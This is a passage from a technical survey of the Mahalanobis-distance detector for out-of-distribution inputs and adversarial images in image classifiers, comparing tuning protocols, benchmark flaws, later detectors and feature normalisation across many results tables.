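Another reviewer argued that every test should treat the outliers as unknown. This reviewer thought the FGSM results were still very good and asked for more emphasis on them. That would have changed the headline result, which the introduction gives as an improvement from 45.6% to 90.9% of LSUN outliers detected, for the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100. When both methods are tuned on FGSM examples, the figures are 31.6% and 56.6%. The Mahalanobis detector is still clearly better, but it misses over 40% of the outliers.

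Tuning on attacks still leaves some choices arbitrary. In *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity*, Techapanurak, Suganuma and Okatani (2019) point out that the strength of the FGSM attack must be chosen, and that Lee and colleagues did not discuss how to choose it.

Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, also removed the true outliers from the tuning, but in a different way. They gave every layer the same weight and chose the step size that most increased the scores of normal images. With DenseNet, the rate fell from the published 82.5% to 43.3% on CIFAR-100 against SVHN, and by 0.2 to 8.8 points on the five other pairs they compared. The weakness on house numbers is therefore not limited to FGSM tuning.

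Techapanurak and colleagues ran Lee and colleagues' code under a protocol from an earlier paper by Shafaei, Schmidt and Little, which tunes a detector on one outlier set and tests it on all the others. The Mahalanobis detector's average AUROC varied widely with the tuning set, and the best tuning set depended on the outliers being detected. Tuning on other resized photographs, such as LSUN, helped detect Tiny ImageNet with a network trained on CIFAR-100. For small grey pictures of clothing, tuning on handwritten digits or printed letters worked best. A designer therefore needs to guess roughly what the outliers will look like, but does not need the exact outliers.

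Lee and colleagues also trained the ResNet on fewer CIFAR-10 images, or gave some of the images random labels, and the Mahalanobis score held up better than ODIN and softmax confidence. The reviewer who had asked about components considered this comparison unfair, because poor training damages the softmax probabilities that ODIN and softmax confidence use. Hsu and colleagues later found the same advantage with small training sets, but their own method, which changes how the network is trained, generally outperformed the Mahalanobis score when there was plenty of data.

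### In what sense the framework is unified

In the title of their 2018 paper, Lee and colleagues called their method a unified framework for detecting outliers and attacks. Both tasks use the same score, with the same features, class means, covariance matrices and distance formula. In the main results, however, they fitted the layer weights and step size separately for each combination of network, training data and abnormal input. The detectors that flagged 98.9% of LSUN images and 96.4% of house numbers were therefore different from each other and from those that caught attacks.

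No one can predict which kind of abnormal input a deployed system will receive next, so the system cannot switch to the matching weights. It could run several detectors at once and flag any input that at least one of them flags, but each detector would add its own false alarms.

Tuning on FGSM examples could unify the two tasks more fully, because one set of weights could then detect both outliers and attacks. Lee and colleagues tested FGSM-tuned detectors on both, including on attacks other than FGSM. However, they prepared the tuning data differently for the two tasks, and every test paired normal images with only one kind of abnormal image. The paper therefore has no results for a single fitted detector tested on several kinds at once. The second figure in each cell of the table above is the best available guide to how such a detector would handle outliers.

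### What the image sets can measure

Twelve of the 18 tests used Tiny ImageNet or LSUN, in versions that Liang and colleagues had shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels and published for their work on ODIN. *CSI* (2020), a paper on a different detection method, reports that a faulty resizing procedure had left visible noise in these images. To find out how much the noise mattered, it tests a score that uses no neural network. The score adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixel values, which gives the image's total variation, and measures how far the sum is from the average for the training images:

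s(x) = | TV(x) − average TV of the training images |

For CIFAR-10, this score detected the resized LSUN images with an AUROC of 95.7% and the resized ImageNet images with 90.5%. The LSUN result is higher than the 94.1% that Lee and colleagues reported for ODIN with a ResNet. The *CSI* paper built new outlier sets from the same two collections with a correct resizing operation, and on those the AUROC fell to 44.1% and 52.8%, about as good as guessing. A method can therefore get a high AUROC on the original files by reacting to noise, without detecting that the objects are unfamiliar.

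Anirudh and Thiagarajan measured the effect of resizing more directly in *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (2022). They shrank the same LSUN photographs in four ways and tested several detectors on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. One detector, based on Gram matrices, looks for unusual features at many layers, as the full Mahalanobis detector does. It wrongly accepted 1.8% of the outliers after nearest-neighbour resizing, which keeps some pixels and discards the rest, and 46% to 49% after the three smoother methods. The rate for softmax confidence changed much less, from 41.5% to between 45% and 48%.

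They did not include the Mahalanobis detector in that comparison, so the evidence that it also reacts to resizing is indirect. Hsu and colleagues tested their untuned version of the detector on both resized LSUN images and small patches cut from LSUN images at full resolution. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, it flagged 82.6% of the resized images but only 31.6% of the patches, while softmax confidence flagged about 23% of each. The two sets also differ in other ways. A patch shows less of the scene, and Techapanurak and colleagues noticed that the published patches have a black border two pixels wide. Still, the result fits an observation by Lee and colleagues, who named LSUN and Tiny ImageNet as cases where early layers detected outliers better than the final one. Early layers respond mainly to fine detail, where resizing leaves traces.

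The tests with SVHN do not have this flaw, but house numbers look nothing like the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10. None of the 18 tests used outliers as close to the training data as CIFAR-100 is to CIFAR-10. Anirudh and Thiagarajan later tested a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 images as outliers. A version of the Mahalanobis detector tuned with outlier data had an AUROC of 88.2%, the same as ODIN, and wrongly accepted 58.4% of the outliers.

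The detector had always beaten softmax confidence until it was tested on new outlier sets. Techapanurak and colleagues added Food-101, a set of photographs of dishes, and tuned the Mahalanobis detector on images from it. Even with this tuning, the detector's AUROC with DenseNet was 80.4% on CIFAR-10 and 67.1% on CIFAR-100, against 89.9% and 84.4% for softmax confidence. With a wider type of ResNet, the Mahalanobis detector was ahead by one or two percentage points.

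Easy outliers can hide failures of this kind almost completely. *A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning* (2020) applied the detector to a network trained on Tiny ImageNet. The detector accepted none of the handwritten digits or random noise as in-distribution, but it accepted 92.3% of the photographs in VOC12, a collection of everyday scenes and objects, and 67.3% of a set of photographs from the internet. Averaging the results over many sets of digits and noise would have made the same detector look nearly perfect.

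The method's results may also look better because the test images were small. Hsu and colleagues trained a ResNet on photographs from 173 classes of DomainNet, resized to 224 × 224 pixels, and used photographs from the other 172 classes as outliers. Their untuned Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 53.6%, compared with 75.1% for softmax confidence. At a threshold that rejects 5% of normal images, it flagged 5.1% of images from the new classes, which is no better than chance. On random noise, its AUROC was above 99%. The experiment differed from the original tests in image size, classes and how close the outliers were to the training data, so it does not show which difference caused the failure.

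The 2018 results are still good evidence that the features of these networks contain information that separates the chosen image sets, and that a detector with a handful of fitted settings can extract more of it than ODIN can. They provide little evidence about outliers that resemble the training classes or that nobody anticipated.

### How later researchers used the detector

Later papers often removed the parts of the method that needed outliers. *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) kept the tuning but used only the version tuned on adversarial images when comparing its own method with others, on the grounds that this gives more realistic estimates. *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection* (2021) dropped the weighted combination of layers because fitting the weights requires explicit outliers. Changing the input is also slow. Techapanurak and colleagues found that the full detector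 on a DenseNet took 0.67 seconds for a batch of 128 images, compared with 0.19 seconds for ODIN and 0.08 seconds for their own method, which needs only one forward pass.

Newer detectors are also difficult to tune without outliers. In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that the ranking of several of them changes with the tuning set, though they did not test the Mahalanobis score. They compared tuning on random noise, on FGSM images and on classes held out from training, which requires retraining the network without those classes. On the task of distinguishing CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10, a detector with three settings had an AUROC of 71.8% after tuning on noise, 85.7% with FGSM images and 86.2% with held-out classes. A nearest-neighbour detector with a single setting varied by less than 0.1 points. The full Mahalanobis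 detector has more settings than either, and the plain distance has none. A later paper's result for "Mahalanobis" may therefore describe a simpler detector than the one that beat ODIN in 2018.

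## Tests of whether a detector tuned on one attack catches others

Researchers have published many ways to make adversarial examples, and a designer cannot tune a detector on all of them. In separate tests, Lee and colleagues therefore tuned their detector either on examples of the attack it had to detect or only on FGSM, the crudest of their four attacks. They compared it with two earlier detectors that also look for unusual features but measure how unusual they are in different ways. Unless otherwise noted, the attacks below are fixed, meaning they are not adapted to the detector.

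### Kernel density and local intrinsic dimensionality

Kernel density measures how closely training images of the predicted class surround the input in feature space. For n such images x₁, …, xₙ, it is, up to a constant factor,

KD(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ exp(−‖f(x) − f(xᵢ)‖² / σ²)

The bandwidth σ sets how far a training image's influence reaches. With σ = 1, an image at distance 1 adds 0.37 to the sum, one at distance 2 adds 0.018, and one at distance 3 adds 0.0001, so only close neighbours matter. Lee and colleagues combined the sum with the softmax confidence using logistic regression.

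Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. Points spread evenly along a line double in number when the radius doubles. On a flat surface they quadruple, and in m dimensions they increase by a factor of 2ᵐ. The growth rate therefore reveals m, even if the features are lists of 512 numbers. The idea behind the detector is that normal features lie near a surface of low dimension, and that an attack pushes them off it into surroundings that extend in more directions. If r₁, …, r_k are the distances from the input to its k nearest neighbours, in increasing order, the estimate is

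LID(x) = −[ (1/k) Σᵢ log(rᵢ / r_k) ]⁻¹

A hundred neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3, …, 100, as on a line, give an LID estimate of 1.03. If the distances are the square roots of those numbers, as on a plane, the estimate doubles to 2.07. The supplement by Lee and colleagues omits the final reciprocal, so the printed formula would give 1/m instead of m. This is probably a misprint, because they used the original LID software.

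They took the neighbours from batches of 100 images, computed an LID score at the end of each block of the network, and combined the scores by logistic regression. The Mahalanobis detector uses the same blocks and the same kind of regression, so its comparison with LID is fairly direct. However, only the Mahalanobis detector changes the input before scoring it, and the two detectors it is compared with use Euclidean distance.

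### Results when the attack is known

The table gives the AUROC of each detector for the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with separate tuning for each attack:

| Detector | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density with softmax confidence | 81.2% | 82.3% | 81.1% | 55.9% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 99.7% | 96.3% | 88.5% | 82.2% |
| Mahalanobis | 99.9% | 99.6% | 91.6% | 95.8% |

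Across six networks and four attacks, the Mahalanobis detector beat LID in 23 of 24 comparisons. The exception was DeepFool on the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, where LID scored 85.1% and Mahalanobis 83.4%. Its average lead was largest on Carlini-Wagner images, at nine percentage points.

An attack can cause more classification errors without being harder to detect. This ResNet mislabeled almost all BIM images, yet the Mahalanobis detector separated them from normal images almost perfectly. Carlini-Wagner, which alters images much less, was harder to detect.

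The introduction to the 2018 paper says the TNR at 95% TPR on Carlini-Wagner images rose from 82.9% to 95.8%, but the results table lists almost the same figures, 82.2% and 95.8%, as AUROC. In the outlier tests, the FGSM-tuned detector for the same ResNet had an AUROC of 95.5% on house numbers but flagged only 75.8% of them, so at a usable threshold it could also flag well under 95.8% of Carlini-Wagner images.

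### Results when the detector has seen only FGSM

In the second test, Lee and colleagues fitted the layer weights and step size on FGSM images and then tried the detector on the other three attacks. Each cell gives the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC, first with tuning on the attack being tested and then with tuning on FGSM:

| Network and training data | BIM | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
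| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 99.8% → 99.5% | 83.4% → 83.4% | 87.3% → 88.0% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 99.2% → 98.3% | 77.6% → 75.6% | 87.1% → 86.2% |
| DenseNet, SVHN | 99.3% → 99.1% | 95.1% → 93.5% | 97.0% → 97.0% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 99.6% → 98.9% | 91.6% → 78.1% | 95.8% → 93.9% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 96.9% → 96.4% | 85.3% → 82.0% | 91.8% → 91.0% |
| ResNet, SVHN | 97.2% → 95.4% | 95.7% → 72.2% | 92.2% → 86.7% |

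The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC changed by less than two points in 14 of the 18 cases. On average it fell by 3.1 points, compared with 11.2 for LID. The FGSM-tuned Mahalanobis detector also beat the FGSM-tuned LID detector in every case. LID's worst result was on BIM images for the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, where its AUROC fell from 96.9% to 55.8%.

The good results on BIM are the least surprising, because BIM is FGSM applied repeatedly. DeepFool, which works differently, caused the two large falls. On the ResNet trained on SVHN, the Mahalanobis detector scored 72.2%, below kernel density's 84.3%. The class means and covariance matrices come from the training images and were identical in both tests, so the whole 23.5-point fall must come from the step size and a few layer weights.

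On the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, the kernel density detector tuned on FGSM had an AUROC of only 3.1% for BIM images. It rated a random BIM image as more normal than a random real image about 97% of the time. The detector separated the two groups well but ranked them in the wrong order. Reversing its output would have given an AUROC of 96.9%, almost the same as the 96.8% it reached when tuned on BIM.

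This is probably because the two attacks move the features to different places. FGSM takes a single step, which may leave an image in a sparse region between classes. BIM keeps increasing the classifier's error and can carry the image deep into the wrong class, where both density and softmax confidence are high. Suppose the log-density is about −3 for normal images, −6 for FGSM images and −1 for BIM images. A regression fitted on the first two groups would score denser images as more normal, so it would rate BIM images as the most normal of all.

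The same reversal occurred on the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, where the AUROC was 16.2%. The Mahalanobis detector did not show this reversal on any network, possibly because it uses inner layers and low-variance directions, which an attack on the final class scores does not have to control.

### Combining layers without attacked images

If fitted weights are what fails to transfer, a designer can try to combine the layers without fitting weights on attacks at all. Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021), in *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers*, do this by converting every layer's score to a p-value. Their main version works in four steps:

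1. At each layer, it finds the input's k nearest neighbours among clean labelled images and counts how many belong to each class. It compares the counts kᵢ with the usual shares πᵢ for images with the same predicted class, using the statistic T = Σᵢ kᵢ log(kᵢ / (k πᵢ)). T is zero if the counts match the usual shares exactly, and grows as they diverge.
2. It converts T to a p-value, the fraction of clean images with a T at least as large. For normal inputs, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 at every layer, so the layers need no weights to put them on a common scale.
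3. It adds the logarithms of the layers' p-values, which is Fisher's method for combining independent tests.
4. It repeats the calculation for every class that the input might truly belong to. The final score is the logarithm of the largest combined p-value among the other classes, divided by the combined p-value for the predicted class.

Step 4 scores attacks and outliers differently. An adversarial image of a dog that the classifier labels "cat" should look unusual for a cat but typical of a dog. An outlier may not look typical of any class, so for outliers the score uses only the p-value for the predicted class.

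For example, suppose images labelled "cat" usually have 80% cats, 10% dogs and 10% horses among their neighbours. An input labelled "cat" has three cats and seven dogs among its ten neighbours at one layer. Then T = 3 log(3/8) + 7 log(7/1) ≈ 10.7. If only 1% of clean "cat" images have a T at least that large, the p-value is 0.01. If the p-value at a second layer is 0.2, the combined value for "cat" is 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002. If the same calculation for "dog" gives 0.3, the score is log(0.3/0.002) ≈ 5, which is strong evidence of an attack.

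The weak point is Fisher's method, which assumes that the tests are independent, because layers of one network are not. Raghuram and colleagues also tried the harmonic mean of the p-values, which is designed for dependent tests, but it worked no better. The choice of layers mattered more in some cases. They measured average precision, which summarises how many of a detector's alarms are correct and, unlike AUROC, depends on how common attacks are. For a network trained on SVHN, average precision on weak projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks was 74% with all layers and 63% with only the last layer. PGD is a version of BIM that starts from a random point near the image.

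They also reran the Mahalanobis detector, and it transferred less reliably than it had in 2018. When they tuned it on Carlini-Wagner images and tested it on PGD images, it was among the best detectors on CIFAR-10 but not on SVHN or MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They judged its performance poor when it was tuned on PGD and tested on Carlini-Wagner. Lee and colleagues had found good transfer from FGSM to Carlini-Wagner, but the two studies differed in the tuning attack, its strength and the measure of success.

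The p-value method beat the Mahalanobis detector in most of the attack tests, but the Mahalanobis detector did better on outliers. It had an advantage there because it was tuned on half of the outlier classes and then tested on the other half, while the p-value method was given no outliers before testing.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Uniform Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Neural Networks*, also avoid fitting weights on attacks. They fit a sphere around each class's clean features at two layers, an early one and the layer of class scores, and give the two layers equal weight. The early layer was better at detecting outliers, while the class scores were better at detecting some attacks. They report beating the Mahalanobis detector on most test sets. The method still needs some abnormal examples, because they use a set of outliers to choose the early layer.

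### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Later work looks for traces of an attack in other places. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) checks whether a network's layers are consistent with one another. *A Statistical Method for Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Attack Detection with Compressive Sensing Comparison* (Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas, 2025) compares two networks, one of which receives a compressed copy of the image. *FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines the pixels without using the classifier. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests a batch of inputs together.

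| Detector | Attacked images used for fitting | Fixed attacks in the main tests | Comparison with Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | None | FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner, AutoAttack, Square | None |
| Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas | None | FGSM, PGD, Square, DeepFool, Elastic Net, Carlini-Wagner, JSMA | Published 2018 figures, on a different measure |
| Yang and colleagues | One attack at a time, with the others held out | FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner, DAmageNet | None |
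| Zhou and colleagues | None | FGSM, BIM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner, AutoAttack | None |

AutoAttack combines four attacks, including Square, which needs only the classifier's outputs. DAmageNet is a ready-made collection of adversarial images for ImageNet classifiers.

Yun and colleagues hypothesized that an attack's effect grows abruptly at a few layers. They compared clean images with altered copies in 12 combinations of network and dataset. The difference between the two grew beyond its usual range at some layer for 87.5% of attacked copies, but for only 3.6% of copies with harmless changes, such as flipping or cropping.

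The detector has no clean original to compare against, so it uses small auxiliary networks, trained on clean images, to reconstruct each inner layer's features from the last layer's. Its first score rises when the reconstruction errors are large and concentrated in a few layers. The second score measures how much the prediction changes under slight transformations of the image, relative to the change in the features. The detector uses each score's distribution on clean images to convert it to a standard normal value, then adds the squares. Squaring makes an unusually low score count as suspicious too, which guards against the kind of reversal that made kernel density fail.

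On ImageNet, the combined score had an AUROC of 97.6% for FGSM, 99.99% for PGD and 91.2% for Carlini-Wagner. LID again transferred badly in the same experiments, with an AUROC for PGD of 98.1% when the tuning data included PGD and 52.6% when they did not.

Compression removes some adversarial noise. Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas found that FGSM cut a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to 62.7%, while a second network, trained on compressed images and given compressed copies of the attacked images, reached 81.6%. Their detector measures how far an input lies from each class in both networks and flags it if the two lists of distances differ too much. It flagged 97% to 100% of attacked images for every combination of seven attacks and three datasets.

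These rates are hard to compare with others. The threshold was chosen so that all the clean test images passed, which guaranteed no false alarms on them. In the FGSM experiment, the classifier still labeled 62.7% of the attacked images correctly, so flagging every attacked image means detecting the alteration, whether or not it fooled the classifier.

Their comparison with the Mahalanobis detector is not valid either. It compares these detection rates with AUROC figures from 2018, which came from detectors tuned on each attack separately. It also mixes networks, taking most figures from the DenseNet but the Carlini-Wagner figure for CIFAR-100 from the ResNet.

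*FeatureLens* describes each image by 51 pixel statistics. Most summarise the strength and direction of brightness changes, and others measure the amount of fine detail. A small classifier then learns to tell clean images from attacked ones. Yang and colleagues trained it on one attack and tested it on the others, which is the most direct test of transfer among these four papers.

With the best of three types of classifier, accuracy on held-out attacks averaged about 95%. The lowest result was 86.2%, for a small neural network trained on Carlini-Wagner images and tested on DAmageNet. Its AUROC was still 99.2%, so it ranked the images almost perfectly and lost accuracy because its threshold was misplaced. A threshold set on clean images alone, like the 95% TPR threshold, would probably recover most of the lost accuracy.

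Two other detectors performed well on attacks they were tuned on but averaged only 83% to 86% on held-out attacks. A weakness of detectors that use pixel statistics is that they may respond to how the image files were prepared, as with the badly resized outlier sets.

Zhou and colleagues test whether a batch of recent inputs comes from the same distribution as a set of clean images. They compare how widely the final features spread across the batch and how the features vary when random noise is added to each image. The spread comparison detects both increases and decreases, since an attack may scatter the features or bunch them together.

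If t is the pair of differences and Σ is their covariance on clean batches, the combined statistic is tᵀΣ⁻¹t, which has the same form as a squared Mahalanobis distance but applies to a batch instead of one image. The threshold is set by repeatedly shuffling the batch together with the clean images, splitting them again at random, and recomputing the statistic. This limits false alarms to 5% of clean batches, as long as clean inputs still follow the reference distribution.

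With PGD images and a network trained on CIFAR-10, the test detected every batch of ten attacked images, while the best competing batch test detected 75%. The detection rate fell when batches also contained clean images. In batches of 50, it was 90% when 60% of the images were clean and 35% when 80% were. Measuring the spread alone raised the rate for the 80% clean batches to 78%. Rejecting a batch also doesn't identify which images an attacker altered, so the test is better suited to monitoring than to filtering. Zhou and colleagues left out LID and other detectors of single images because those lack this test's guarantee on false alarms.

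None of the four papers includes a sound comparison with the Mahalanobis detector under the same conditions, so their results do not show how it ranks among newer methods.

### Why an unseen attack is not an adaptive attack

Holding out an attack changes how the attacker searches for an image, but not what the attacker is trying to achieve. FGSM, BIM and PGD, for example, all choose the change δ only to make the classifier's error L(x + δ) as large as possible within the budget. If D is a score that rises for suspicious images, an adaptive attacker can solve a different problem:

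maximise L(x + δ) − λ D(x + δ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The number λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to avoiding detection. A detector may catch every known fixed attack and still miss solutions to this problem, because nobody designed the fixed attacks to keep D low. Testing on more fixed attacks does not show whether the detector would catch these solutions, even if it was tuned on none of those attacks.

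Two of the recent papers include both kinds of test, with very different results. Yun and colleagues attacked their own detector in this way on CIFAR-10, using a threshold that rejects 5% of normal images, and over three quarters of the attacks both fooled the classifier and escaped detection. The detection rate of Zhou and colleagues' detector for batches of ten fell less, from 100% to 82%.

The 2018 results support using the Mahalanobis score rather than LID or kernel density against attackers who do not try to evade the detector, provided the designer tests whether a detector tuned on the chosen attack also catches several others.

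## Comparisons across many pretrained models

Engineers now often build image classifiers by taking a network that others have pretrained on millions of images and fine-tuning it, which means training it further on the classes they need. Many of these networks are transformers, whereas the original tests used ResNets and DenseNets. For pretrained networks, researchers usually compute only the basic Mahalanobis score on the penultimate features.

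The Mahalanobis score works well on some pretrained models and badly on others. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) compares two ImageNet classifiers on NINCO, a set of near-OOD photographs whose makers removed images of ImageNet classes by hand. With the transformer ViT-B-augreg, the score wrongly accepts 31.3% of the outliers at a TPR of 95%. With SwinV2-B, another transformer, it accepts 58.2%, even though SwinV2-B is the more accurate classifier (87.1% against 84.5%). The formula is the same, so the difference must come from the features.

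### The score without class labels

Kamoi and Kobayashi reached their conclusion about low-variance directions with two simplified versions of the score. Their marginal score ignores the class labels and fits a single Gaussian to all the training features:

M′(x) = −(f(x) − μ̂₀)ᵀ Ŝ₀⁻¹ (f(x) − μ̂₀)

Here μ̂₀ is the mean of all the training features and Ŝ₀ is their covariance around it. Their partial score adds up the squared distance over only some of the directions. These are the AUROCs for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the outliers:

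| Directions used | Distance to nearest class mean | Distance to overall mean |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 93.92% | 93.92% |
| The 9 with the highest variance | 88.09% | Not reported |
| The other 503 | 94.05% | 93.94% |

Removing the class means did not change the AUROC, which suggests that the score does not work by measuring how clearly an input belongs to one class. With the change to the input and the combination of layers added back, the AUROC was 99.10% without class labels and 99.14% with them. When tuned on the true outliers, the two versions differed by at most 0.8 points on each of the 18 original outlier tests.

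Much of this agreement follows from algebra. The overall covariance is Ŝ₀ = Ŝ + B, where Ŝ is the tied covariance within classes and B is the covariance of the class means. With K classes, the axes can be chosen after whitening with Ŝ so that B has variance along at most K − 1 of them. Along every other axis, all the class means equal the overall mean and B adds no variance, so both distances contain the same term. With ten classes and 512 features, at least 503 of the 512 terms are identical.

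Class labels still matter in some tests. Without them, the AUROC for DeepFool attacks on the CIFAR-100 ResNet fell from 85.3% to 73.5%. The labels could help or hurt when a detector was tuned on one outlier set and tested on another. For detectors tuned on house numbers and tested on LSUN, removing the labels lowered the AUROC from 98.4% to 93.0% for the CIFAR-10 DenseNet but raised it from 43.4% to 76.7% for the CIFAR-100 ResNet.

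Kamoi and Kobayashi reasoned that if the Mahalanobis score does not measure classification confidence, it should combine well with ODIN, which does. The combination was not reliably better. Adding ODIN's score to the marginal Mahalanobis score raised the AUROC on LSUN from 88.1% to 96.9% for the CIFAR-10 ResNet tuned on house numbers, but lowered it from 76.7% to 56.4% in the same test on the CIFAR-100 ResNet.

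### Relative Mahalanobis distance

House numbers are far-OOD for CIFAR-10, but Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) studied near-OOD inputs in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* and reached almost the opposite conclusion about which directions are useful. They trained a network on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 images as outliers. On average, the outliers were farther out than normal images along the 120 directions with the highest variance, but not along the rest.

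The remaining directions add noise to the score. Suppose 500 directions carry no information about outliers, and each adds the square of a standard normal variable to the distance. Their total averages 500, with a standard deviation of about 32. An outlier whose informative directions add an extra 30 then scores less than one standard deviation above a typical in-distribution image.

Ren and colleagues remove this noise by subtracting D₀², the squared distance to the overall mean that Kamoi and Kobayashi used in their marginal score:

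RMDᵢ(z) = Dᵢ²(z) − D₀²(z)

The confidence score is the negative of the smallest RMDᵢ. Under the Gaussian model, this score compares how likely the features are for the best-fitting class with how likely they are for the training data as a whole. The terms shared by both distances cancel, so with ten classes the score depends on at most nine combinations of the features. The method has no settings to tune.

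In a simulation where normal data and outliers differed along only one direction, the subtraction raised the AUROC from 83% to 100%. The benefit on real models depended on their training:

| Model and task | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet trained from scratch, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 74.9% | 81.0% | 80.1% |
| Vision transformer, pretrained only, same task | 67.2% | 79.9% | Not applicable |
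| The same transformer, fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 | 94.4% | 93.1% | 92.3% |
| BERT language model, pretrained only, unfamiliar user requests | 75.5% | 92.0% | Not applicable |
| BERT, fine-tuned on the familiar requests | 97.9% | 97.6% | 97.0% |

Fine-tuning improved the plain distance so much that the subtraction no longer helped in these two cases. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removes features that do not distinguish the classes. But training does not always help the plain distance. On a network that classifies DNA sequences, the plain distance's AUROC fell from 66.2% after 50,000 training steps to 53.1% after 500,000, while the network's test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7%. The relative distance's AUROC rose with accuracy and ended at 69.0%.

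The subtraction makes detection worse when outliers differ from normal data mainly in the cancelled directions. In Müller and Hein's tests of an ImageNet ResNet-50, it reduced the FPR at 95% TPR on near-OOD images from 75.5% to 64.6%, but raised it on far-OOD images from 32.2% to 61.2%. This network has 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, so at least 1,049 terms cancel. Across 44 ImageNet models, the relative distance lowered the average FPR on near-OOD images from 62.5% to 58.8%, but the average over near and far sets together fell only from 42.5% to 41.8%.

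### Feature lengths and the shared covariance

Müller and Hein traced the score's failure on SwinV2-B to the length (norm) of the feature vector. The choice of directions does not explain this failure.

If a class follows a Gaussian distribution with many features, its feature vectors should have nearly equal lengths. The squared length provably concentrates around tr(S) + ‖μ‖², the total variance plus the squared length of the mean. For example, SwinV2-B has 1,024 features. If they were independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, the squared length would average 1,024 with a standard deviation of about 45, so the length would nearly always be within two or three units of 32.

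Müller and Hein drew simulated features from the Gaussians fitted to SwinV2-B's features. These had nearly constant lengths within each class. The lengths of the real features varied far more, both within and between classes, and the real features had many more extreme values than expected from a Gaussian.

The classes do not share a covariance either. Müller and Hein measured the mismatch along random directions in whitened feature space. They took the relative difference between each class's variance and the shared variance, squared it, and averaged over directions and classes. If every class had 1.5 times the shared variance, the result would be 0.25. The measured value was 0.26 for SwinV2-B and 0.24 for DeiT3-B, another transformer on which the score did badly, but only 0.05 for ViT-B-augreg.

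This can damage detection. Suppose two equally common classes have standard deviations of 1 and 3 along some direction, and the features of the second class are longer. The shared variance is (1 + 9)/2 = 5. An outlier 3 units from the first class's mean is three of that class's standard deviations away, but its squared distance is only 9/5 = 1.8. A normal member of the second class 6 units from its mean is only two standard deviations away, yet its squared distance is 36/5 = 7.2. The outlier is therefore scored as more normal than the real class member.

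SwinV2-B behaves similarly. Images with short feature vectors get small distances and images with long ones get large distances, whether or not the images are normal. Müller and Hein tested this by rescaling the features of NINCO images without changing their direction. The detector flagged every outlier when they doubled the lengths, but none when they halved them or shrank them further, even to zero.

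This explains why earlier work found that the Mahalanobis score often missed synthetic images that should be easy to detect, such as plain black or single-colour ones. These images contain little variation and often produce weak activations, so their feature vectors are short. However, natural outliers such as those in NINCO tend to have longer feature vectors than ImageNet images, so length alone is not a reliable sign of an outlier.

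### Dividing features by their length

*Mahalanobis++* replaces each feature vector z with z/‖z‖, which keeps its direction and sets its length to 1. The class means and covariance must be re-estimated from the normalised features. The rest of the formula stays the same, and the method needs no outliers or retraining.

Müller and Hein tested it on 44 publicly available ImageNet models. The table gives the FPR at 95% TPR for some of them, averaged over five outlier sets:

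| Model | Classification accuracy | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis with normalised features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 87.1% | 43.4% | 41.6% | 26.7% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 88.2% | 35.0% | 27.8% | 18.8% |
| EVA02-L | 90.1% | 27.0% | 19.7% | 17.7% |
| ViT-B, pretrained with CLIP | 86.2% | 42.2% | 43.2% | 28.1% |
| ViT-B-augreg | 84.5% | 46.5% | 25.7% | 28.3% |
| ViT-B-augreg2 | 85.1% | 55.3% | 54.2% | 38.2% |
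| ResNet-50 | 80.9% | 72.0% | 49.5% | 52.0% |
| ResNet-50, contrastive training | 78.7% | 54.0% | 95.5% | 44.5% |
| Average of all 44 | 84.4% | 52.7% | 42.5% | 34.9% |

CLIP pretraining teaches a network to match images with their captions, and contrastive training teaches it to give images of the same class similar features.

Normalisation improved 41 of the 44 models, and the normalised score was the best of 16 detectors on 30 of them. The average gain was 7.6 points, or about 6.6 without the contrastive ResNet-50, which improved by 51 points. Müller and Hein also ran 17 tests with synthetic images on the three models in the main comparison, and counted a test as failed if the detector accepted at least 10% of the images. Before normalisation, the CLIP model failed 14 tests, SwinV2-B failed 10 and a ConvNeXtV2 model failed 5. After normalisation, all three passed every test.

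Near-OOD images remain difficult to detect. The average FPR on them over the 44 models fell from 62.5% to 52.9%, so the detector still accepts more than half of them as in-distribution. Some of the outlier sets contain ImageNet objects by mistake, which inflates the error, but the FPR on the hand-checked NINCO set averaged 42.9%, down from 53.8%.

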